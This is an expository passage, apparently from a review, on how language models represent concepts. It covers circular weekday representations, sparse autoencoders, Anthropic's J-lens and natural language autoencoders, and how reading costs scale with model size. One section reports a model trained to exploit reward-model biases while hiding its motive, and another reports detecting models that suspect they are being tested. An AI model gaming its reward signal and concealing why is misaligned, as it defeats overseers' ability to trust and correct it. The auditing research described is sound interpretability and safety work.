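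They tested this procedure by erasing parts of speech from LLaMA and Pythia models and measuring loss in bits per byte of text. For the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model depends on something that the procedure removes. But for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia, loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 it would have had by guessing from token frequency alone. The procedure must therefore have damaged more than the model's knowledge of parts of speech.

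### Seven days on a circle

The day of the week has seven possible values, and Engels and colleagues found that some models arrange them in order around a circle. If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day i lies at an angle of 2πi/7, or about 51 degrees times i. Its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle:

| Day | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
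| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first axis alone separates Monday from the other days, but it gives the same reading for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. With both axes, all seven days are distinct. Tilting a single axis by about 13 degrees would also give every day a different reading, but the closest two would be only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 between neighbouring days on the circle. If the activations were noisy, a reader would make many more mistakes with this single axis than with both.

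The number of directions needed also depends on the question. One direction is enough to tell whether the day is Wednesday, because the reading along Wednesday's direction is 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for any other day. Two directions are needed only to identify which of the seven days it is.

Some concepts that take two numbers to describe can be split into two separate concepts. Latitude and longitude, for example, are roughly independent, so a model could treat them separately. Engels and colleagues therefore call a concept irreducible only if no rotation splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They searched for such concepts by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder weights. They found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Most of the groups had no such clear interpretation,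 so these circles may be unusual.

### What the models do with the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On a similar task with months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 of the day prompts and 10 of the month prompts correctly, so having a circle isn't enough for a model to do calendar arithmetic.

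In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation at the day's token to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answers depended mainly on the angle.

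These experiments show that two directions can be enough to specify the day. They don't show that the model represents the day only in that plane, because the researchers averaged out everything else in case the model represented it elsewhere too. Replacing the day without that step may take more directions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to swap days and months in Llama 3.1 8B. Subspaces of eight dimensions worked best, and eight was the most they tried for these tasks.

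Feucht and colleagues also found that the model uses the circle to identify the month a question starts from, but calculates in a different representation instead of moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying activations from the month question into an addition problem often made it answer 14. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, and the model uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

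Positions between the days on the circle may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "notably dusty" shifted it by a similar amount, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

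Gupta and colleagues also found that when they moved an early activation steadily around the circle, the model's behaviour changed in seven steps. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Days are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour or temperature might well behave differently.

If they are right, we could equally well describe the days as seven concepts that never occur together and share two dimensions, much like the circle that Gurnee and colleagues worked out for phrases. A concept then has one direction if we count "Wednesday" as the concept and two if we count "day of the week", although the activations are the same.

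### Curved concepts in a sparse dictionary

The sparsity penalty pushes an SAE toward seven concepts, one for each day. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so describing the circle by its two axes takes four latents, one for each end of each axis. Averaged over the seven days, their activations add up to 1.27. With one latent per day, only one is active at a time and the sum is 1, so the penalty is lower. The resulting dictionary has no single latent for the day of the week.

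In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts that vary along a curve or surface, including colours, temperatures, years and days. The SAEs spread each concept over many overlapping and partly redundant latents, when ideally they would use only as many as the concept has dimensions. As a result, the reconstruction kept improving long after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions. For years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they fired for every tenth year, and others carried information about the decade.

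Someone who reads years from an SAE therefore has to find a group of latents, and any one of them could be misleading. The latent for the last digit would look like a detector for years such as 1937 and 1947, with no obvious reason to exclude other years. Bhalla and colleagues also found that similarity between decoder weights, which Engels and colleagues had used to group latents, was a poor guide to which latents belong together. Statistics on which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better. They also revealed a previously unlabelled group that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

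There are many equally good ways to divide a curve among latents, which Bhalla and colleagues suggest is one reason dictionaries differ between training runs. A better training method might reduce the redundancy, but a more basic problem would remain if different parts of a model describe the same activation in different ways.

On a Thursday, the activation in our example is Thursday's own direction, which equals −0.90 times the first axis plus 0.43 times the second. Suppose one part of the model reads the Thursday direction and another reads the first axis. A probe could recover either reading from a single direction. But a dictionary has to describe the activation as a sum, and adding the Thursday direction to the two-axis description would give twice the activation.

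The problem could be much worse for richer concepts. A model might describe a thousand animals by fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, so that "elephant" is one particular combination. Some of its circuits might look up facts about elephants, while others use size, perhaps for houses as well as animals. No single dictionary makes both kinds of circuit look simple. If it lists animals, a circuit that uses size will appear to have small connections to all thousand, and if it lists attributes, a circuit for elephants will appear to depend on all fifty.

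This model couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes, so arguably the attributes are the only real concepts it can represent. But "elephant" would still matter for understanding any circuit that reads that combination of attributes. The example is hypothetical, and it is unclear how often real models work this way. The example is compatible with the claim that every concept has its own direction, and contradicts only the claim that activations are sums of those directions. A probe depends only on the first claim, while an SAE depends on both.

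## Reading many concepts with one tool in Claude

With ordinary probes, the work of finding a concept must be repeated for each new one, and the latents of a sparse autoencoder still need labels. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods whose output is already in words. If building such a tool takes F units of work, and identifying and checking each concept then takes c, reading n concepts takes F/n + c units per concept on average. This average falls toward c as n grows.

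### From a nudge to a list of words

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find which concepts a neuron's output promotes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose we nudge the residual stream at one layer and one token. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final stream at that token and at later ones. If the nudge is small, the change is nearly proportional to it, so we can describe the change with a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the change in number i of the final stream per unit of change in number j of the earlier one.

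The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. The researchers therefore averaged it over the tokens they nudged, over all the tokens where the effect could appear, and over 1,000 ordinary prompts of 128 tokens each. That gives one matrix, J, for each layer. Writing h for the stream at the earlier layer and u for the weights that the model uses to score a token from the final stream, and leaving out a rescaling step,

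reading for a word = u · (J × h) = v · h

v = Jᵀ × u

So v is a labeled direction at that layer. Computing the reading for every word and sorting the results ranks the words by how strongly the activation tends to make the model say them, now or later.

The averaging separates what an activation means from how one prompt happens to use it. Suppose a nudge raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of four prompts. It also raises the score of "8" by 4 in the one prompt that asks about legs, but not at all in the other three. On average it raises "spider" by 2 and "8" by 1, so "spider" ranks first, even though "8" would rank first in the prompt about legs.

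None of this requires labels, but it does require one backward pass per prompt for each number in the stream. Each pass covers every layer at once. For a stream of 4,096 numbers, 1,000 prompts take about 4.1 million passes. In tests on Sonnet 4.5, ten prompts were enough to beat two older lenses, which would reduce the total to about 41,000 passes.

### Twenty-five words at a time

A vocabulary usually has more tokens than the stream has numbers, so the word directions overlap, and any activation can be written as a sum of enough of them. The researchers therefore define the "J-space" as the activations that can be written as a sum of a few word directions, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such sum.

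To choose 25, the researchers added word directions one at a time until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. The median stopping point was about 25, in layers from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Those 25 directions accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of what a layer represents is outside the J-space.

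Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the capacity at a few dozen concepts. That figure counts words, and one concept can take up many words. After Sonnet 4.5 had read the first few items in a list of 80 related words, such as animals, nearly all 80 ranked in the top 25 at one layer or another, including animals it had not yet read. The model was apparently representing "animals", which the lens showed as dozens of names. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any point, and only one or two at any single layer.

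### Soccer, rugby and spiders

In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the J-lens reading. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the soccer and rugby directions in the activation, the model answered "Rugby" instead. For example, the swap would change 3 units of soccer and 0.5 of rugby to 0.5 of soccer and 3 of rugby, leaving everything at right angles to the two directions unchanged.

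This result partly follows from the method, since the lens finds directions by their effect on the model's output. A harder test is whether the model also uses them in reasoning. Neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer, "8", mentions a spider. But "spider" appeared in the readings from intermediate layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer to "6". On 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three Claude models, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

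The model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number of legs. The spider direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case swapping the animals would replace the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers.

For the sports experiment and others like it, the researchers also used another representation of a concept, the model's average activation when it was asked to talk about that concept. They split this into a J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at equal strength. Swapping the word directions succeeded in 88%.

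An ordinary probe fitted to whole activations could easily get most of its signal from the other 93%. It could then detect the concept very well from a part that has little to do with what the model reports.

Swaps worked less well across a wider range of questions. Exchanging France for China changed the answers about a country's capital, language and continent all at once, as it should. But only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original word's direction had been only weakly active, which suggests that the model represented those concepts in some other way.

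### Concepts without a word

The J-lens can name a concept only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A reader who sees "prompt" and "injection" has to guess that they belong together. Some concepts may have no short name. The list also doesn't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without any sign of which describes which.

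Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried adding longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the stopping points and computed

direction = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (average for this word − average for all words)

This is the formula LEACE uses for its reading direction, apart from the small term λI, which keeps the calculation stable. The resulting "template lens" found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, and it did much better than the J-lens on multi-token concepts. But someone has to list each word in advance, and each one takes a few hundred runs of the model, so the work of finding concepts again grows with the number of concepts.

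A more serious omission is that models can use information without putting it in the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings for all three tasks, but only the first two depended on it.

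An empty reading is poor evidence that a concept is absent. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, even though the model must have been tracking line length to break the lines in about the right place. Numbers appeared once the model was asked how long a line was.

When the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each token over a wide band of layers, accuracy on multi-step questions fell nearly to zero, while multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. This gives some idea of how much of the model's processing happens outside those directions. Readings from the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and it is unclear whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or whether the lens fails there.

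### The J++ lens and work outside Anthropic

Some of the tokens in the average contribute very noisy derivatives. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also uses a less noisy backward pass from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious words.

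The changes still produce one matrix per layer, so reading takes no more computation than before. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, these matrices revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, though they ask readers to treat this result as preliminary. The changes should reduce noise, but a single matrix feeding the same vocabulary still can't be used to name a concept that has no token.

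Others have applied the J-lens to open models. *JLence* is an independent version that runs on a single Mac, for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. This shows that a personal computer can handle the computation, but not whether the J-space exists in those models.

Elie, in *J-space, open models*, reports measurements on six open models. An AI agent ran the experiments almost on its own and wrote most of the article, and Elie, who is not a specialist, warns that the design may not make sense to someone who is. With that in mind, one measurement is useful for counting. Elie took the directions for 4,096 common tokens and asked how many independent directions they amount to, using the participation ratio:

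PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. Four directions with equal shares give a PR of 4, but shares of 4, 4, 1 and 1 give 100/34, or about 2.9. In the middle layers, the 4,096 word directions had a PR of only 200 to 600. If that is right, many of the word directions are near-duplicates, and a tool with tens of thousands of labels provides far fewer separate readings than labels.

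The page also shows why such results need checking. In sequences of 128 tokens, the effect of a nudge in the middle layers seemed to stay almost the same from about 12 tokens later to 96. In sequences of 4,096 tokens, it faded considerably over the same distance. In one Qwen model, the share remaining at 96 tokens fell from 0.56 to 0.26. The directions themselves hardly changed.

Much of the published criticism concerns the comparison with theories of consciousness in which a "global workspace" makes information available to the whole brain. One objection bears on how much work it takes to find concepts. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* recounts neuroscientist Erik Hoel's point that an older tool, the logit lens, already captures much of the same structure. The logit lens reads an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. This amounts to leaving out J, so the tool needs no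 work beforehand to find concepts.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues concede the point and say they find the logit lens very useful. In their comparison, the J-lens was only modestly better than the logit lens at revealing intermediate steps in multi-step factual questions, but clearly better for rhymes, arithmetic and translation. Among the layers where the J-lens works, its advantage was greatest in the earlier ones. On the multi-step questions, ablating J-lens directions also disturbed the model's output about twice as much as ablating logit lens directions. For someone reading late layers, the logit lens, which needs no fitting, may be good enough.

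### Turning an activation into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids the limits of a vocabulary by writing a short text about each activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to produce the original activation:

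text = verbalizer(h)

ĥ = reconstructor(text)

loss = average squared distance between h and ĥ

As with a sparse autoencoder, the idea is that a good description must contain enough to rebuild the activation. The score is the share of variation explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the activations' average squared distance from their mean. If that distance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

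The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer has to learn by reinforcement because its output is a series of separate words, which can't be adjusted smoothly. The verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor uses each one, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the kind that led to a small error.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense. The two copies of the model could invent a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score went up. So the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of a passage. They also added a penalty to keep the verbalizer from drifting too far. Training on the summaries alone gave scores of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised them to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions,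 shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so there was little sign of a hidden code.

Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had concluded that the user's first language was Russian. These descriptions led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

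### The hidden motive

The researchers ran a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that colleagues had trained to have a hidden motive. It was trained on invented documents about 52 biases in the systems that score models during training. It learned to exploit most of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, while concealing why. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind this behaviour.

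Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor with no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring systems, while the output of one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases.

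It is less certain that the motive was in the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the biases. It could have detected something related in the activation and supplied the rest from its own weights. That would still help an auditor, but the verbalizer would not be reading the motive from the activation as a probe would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer may infer more than the activation contains.

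Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, and reports finding them in 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. A transcript counted if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test, so one false alarm per thousand descriptions would be enough to flag about 5% of transcripts. The difference between the two percentages is therefore more informative than either one alone.

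### Descriptions that are false

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Such errors survive because the verbalizer is rewarded when the reconstructor gets close to the right activation, which may happen even if the description names the wrong Korean chronicle. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while the reconstruction score rose, so a higher score doesn't mean more accurate text.

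Other tests have been less favourable. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of descriptions that were true of the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. According to the post, this would cast doubt on the usefulness of NLAs if it held at larger scale. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that most names in the descriptions were false for a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. Rewarding names that occur in the text made them more accurate without losing the information needed for reconstruction. This result comes from one model and its author's first post, and the check only looks for exact matches. The check also can't verify claims about what a model is thinking, because there is no text to compare them with.

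A J-lens reading can't contain a detail invented in this way, because it is a fixed weighted sum. It can be hard to interpret, but the same activation always gives the same list.

### The price of one more concept

Consider a model with 8 billion weights, a stream of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. These are rough figures for reading one activation at one layer:

| | Probe for one concept | J-lens | NLA |
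|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to build it | Labelled examples | 10 to 1,000 unlabelled prompts | Written summaries, then reinforcement |
| Numbers to store | 4,096 | 17 million | More than 8 billion |
| Multiplications per reading | 4,096 | 4,096 for one word, 540 million for all | About 4 trillion |

Once someone has computed a word's direction, the J-lens takes exactly as much computation to read as a probe. Producing the ranked list takes more, mainly because it requires scoring the whole vocabulary. An NLA takes about a billion times as much computation as a probe, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation and every token takes a full run of the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use an NLA to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

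An NLA's two models add up to less than two full copies of the original, because the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one being read. For Llama 3.3 70B, that is layer 53 of 80, according to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. After training, reading needs only the verbalizer.

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, or 576 processor-hours. Aligning one variable in Alpaca took about an hour and a half on one processor, so 576 processor-hours would be enough for about 380 such alignments, although Alpaca is a much smaller model. Dividing the 576 processor-hours among 10,000 concepts gives about three and a half minutes each.

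If each of those concepts took an hour to check, checking them all would take 10,000 hours. With the J-lens, a researcher can test a word's direction once and keep using it, because the direction stays the same. An NLA writes a new description every time, so the researcher has to recheck any claim that matters whenever it appears.

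## How the cost of one concept changes with model size

Measurements so far range from one neuron to several hundred directions for a single concept. The table gives one example of each kind. The last column lists the largest model researchers tested.

| Concept | Count | Share | Standard met | Evidence | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 neuron | 1 in 524,000 neurons | Distinguishes French from other languages | Correlation | Pythia 6.9B |
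| Colorado | 1 neuron | 1 in the 4,096 of a layer's chosen experts | A short description predicts when it fires strongly | Mostly correlation | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Plural subject | About 200 neurons, counted at each token | 1 in 14,000 | Reproduces nearly all of the preference for the right verb | Cause | Gemma 2 9B |
| Begins with S | 1 main latent, plus scattered exceptions | 1 in at least 16,000 latents | F1 of 0.81 | Mostly correlation | Gemma 2 2B |
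| Price above the lower bound | 200 to 400 directions | 5–10% of the stream | About 90% of swaps give the predicted answer | Cause | Alpaca 7B |
| Gender | 1 direction to remove | 1 in 768 | No linear reader beats guessing | Correlation | BERT (0.1B) |
| An unnamed animal, such as "spider" | 1 direction per word | Stream width not published | 70% of swaps give the intended answer | Cause | Claude Opus 4.5 |

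The counts differ partly because they use different units. Reading Alpaca's 200 to 400 directions requires the same 4,096 numbers as reading one direction, but hundreds of times as many weights. French and gender both have a count of one, but reading gender requires 768 numbers per token, compared with one for French.

The counts also serve different purposes. Detecting French requires only one good copy of the information, while the circuit for verbs and the swap in Alpaca have to account for the model's answer. Some counts are much closer to a true minimum than others. The one for gender is a proven minimum, unlike the one for Alpaca. Stricter standards would probably raise several of the counts.

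We can't read a trend with model size from the last column, because the concept and the method change along with the model. To find one, we need to measure the same concept with the same method on models of many sizes.

### Neurons per prediction in 23 models

In November 2026, inneratom-ai published such a measurement for 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It builds on a finding by Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire that silencing most of the neurons in one model's chosen experts raised its loss by only 2.9%. For every model, inneratom-ai limited the rise in loss to 2.9% and measured what share of the neurons it had to keep on each token to stay within that limit. Six of the models were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token.

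In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 0.66 |
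| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 0.57 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 0.43 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 0.24 |

The exponents follow from the other columns:

exponent = ln(rise in neurons) / ln(rise in weights)

For Gemma 3, the exponent is ln 20.5 / ln 100 = 3.02 / 4.61 = 0.66. With an exponent of 1, the number of neurons would be proportional to the number of weights. Doubling the weights raises the number of neurons needed by 58% at Gemma's exponent and by 18% at Granite's. These figures are rough because each uses only the smallest and largest models in a family.

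Much of the rise in Gemma 3 comes from depth. The smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number needed per layer rises only sixfold, from about 780 to 4,600. The budget may also be stricter for larger models, which usually start with a lower loss. A 2.9% rise in loss is 0.087 for a model that starts at 3.0, but only 0.058 for one that starts at 2.0.

Other research supports the finding that the share falls as models grow. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many activations they could silence before a model lost 1% of its accuracy on a set of nine tasks. Larger Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 models generally tolerated more silencing, though the amount did not depend on size alone and varied considerably between tasks. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient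 Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) extends the result to mixture-of-experts models with up to 397 billion weights. Some of the unneeded neurons may never fire. Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found that larger models have more such neurons, and more that simply detect particular tokens.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, because each one's strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But a component called the router decides which tokens each expert receives, so the neurons may respond to few kinds of token because they receive few kinds. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's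 model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

Like Goodfire's original figure, these figures count the neurons needed for a whole prediction, not for one concept. If every concept took ten neurons and no two concepts shared any, the smallest Gemma 3 model would use 1,400 concepts per token and the largest would use 28,600. But if the largest model also used 1,400 concepts, again with no shared neurons, each would take about 200 neurons. The study doesn't show which case is right.

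### Neurons per concept

When the goal is only to detect a concept, larger models seem to need fewer neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski reported the average AUC over 113 tasks for probes with 1, 4 and 16 neurons. From their results, we can estimate how many neurons a probe needs to reach an AUC of 0.90. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.888 with four neurons and 0.906 with 16, so it would need about ten, assuming that each doubling of the neurons adds the same amount to the AUC. Llama 3.1 8B would need about three. In Gemma 3, the estimate falls from 14 neurons at 1 billion weights to four at 4 billion, and in Qwen 3 from eight at 4 billion to four at 8 billion.

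These are averages, so some concepts could still need more neurons in the larger model. The averages are consistent with the 23-model study, because a larger model may use more concepts for each prediction while the best few neurons for a given concept recover it better.

Counts of the parts that causally affect a model's output seem to rise with model size. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied four tasks, including subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Larger models generally needed larger circuits, although models of different sizes solved each task in much the same way.

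This doesn't show that the concepts became more spread out, because the units were connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and a larger model divides its computation among many more of these. The researchers left out the models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights because finding their circuits took too much computation. Arora and colleagues searched for neuron circuits in two sizes of Gemma 2, but mainly to compare kinds of unit.

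*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models infer a concept from examples in the prompt. Capturing 95% of the variation in a layer took more dimensions in Llama 3.1 70B than in smaller models, but statistical tests found fewer dimensions shared across contexts in the 70B model.

### The price of a probe

A dense probe needs one weight for each number in the residual stream, so its reading cost grows with the width of the stream. Width grows much more slowly than the number of weights. Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices whose two sides both grow with the stream, so roughly

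weights ≈ constant × layers × width²

A model with 100 times the weights has a stream ten times as wide if the number of layers stays the same, or 4.6 times as wide if the number of layers grows in proportion to the width.

Google's published specifications for Gemma 3 allow a direct comparison:

| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 270 million | 27 billion | 100 |
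| Layers | 18 | 62 | 3.4 |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 1,333,248 | 36 |
| Numbers in the stream | 640 | 5,376 | 8.4 |
| Multiplications for one probe | 640 | 5,376 | 8.4 |
| Multiplications for a probe at every layer | 11,520 | 333,312 | 29 |

The large model has 3.4 times as many layers as the small one, and the formula predicts that its stream is 5.4 times as wide. The actual ratio is 8.4, mainly because about 168 million of the small model's weights are in its vocabulary table, which has 640 numbers for each of 262,144 tokens. Without the vocabulary tables, the large model has about 250 times as many weights as the small one, and the formula predicts a stream about 8.5 times as wide.

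As a model grows, a probe adds proportionally less to the computation needed to run it. Running a dense model takes roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so one probe adds about one part in 420,000 to the small model's computation and one part in 5 million to the large model's. Running 10,000 probes at one layer of Gemma 3 27B would add only 0.2%.

As models get larger, the computation needed to find where to read a concept grows faster than the computation needed to read it. A researcher who doesn't know the right layer has to fit a probe at each one, and the model has to process every labelled example, which takes about 100 times as much computation in the larger model. The number of labelled examples need not grow much, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski used at most about 1,000 training examples per task for models of every size.

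### The price of a dictionary

An SAE has to find a place for many concepts at once. Each latent has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every number in the stream, so

weights ≈ 2 × width × latents

A dictionary of 262,144 latents for one layer of Gemma 3 27B has 2.8 billion weights. Dictionaries of that size for all 62 layers would have about 175 billion in total, more than six times as many as the model.

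Larger models probably need dictionaries with more latents, so the amount that must be read for each dictionary likely rises faster than the stream's width. For a probe, it rises only with the width. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that reconstruction error falls as a power law as dictionaries grow. According to the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), the same work found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error with the same number active.

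In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

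A dictionary 32 times as large thus had only about 11 times as many live latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token in all three dictionaries, so there were few to examine at any one token. But the most strongly active latents are not always the important ones. When the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but they ranked only 97th and 70th by strength of activation.

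Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. As a rough rule, a dictionary has a latent for a concept if the concept occurs more often than once in N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. The largest dictionary has about 12 million live latents, so it should miss most concepts that occur less often than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents.

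They suggest this may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection occurs about 1/n as often as the most common. The millionth most common concept is then ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If an SAE learns concepts roughly in order of frequency, it has to learn ten times as many to reach one that is ten times rarer.

Training would require even more computation. If a latent has to fire a certain number of times before the SAE learns it, the amount of text needed grows in proportion to the number of latents. Computation is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of text, so it grows with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much computation. For a single layer of Gemma 3 27B, a dictionary with a billion latents would have about 10.8 trillion weights,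 400 times as many as the model itself.

Researchers would also have difficulty telling whether such a latent works. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million, so they would almost certainly count even a perfect latent for it as dead.

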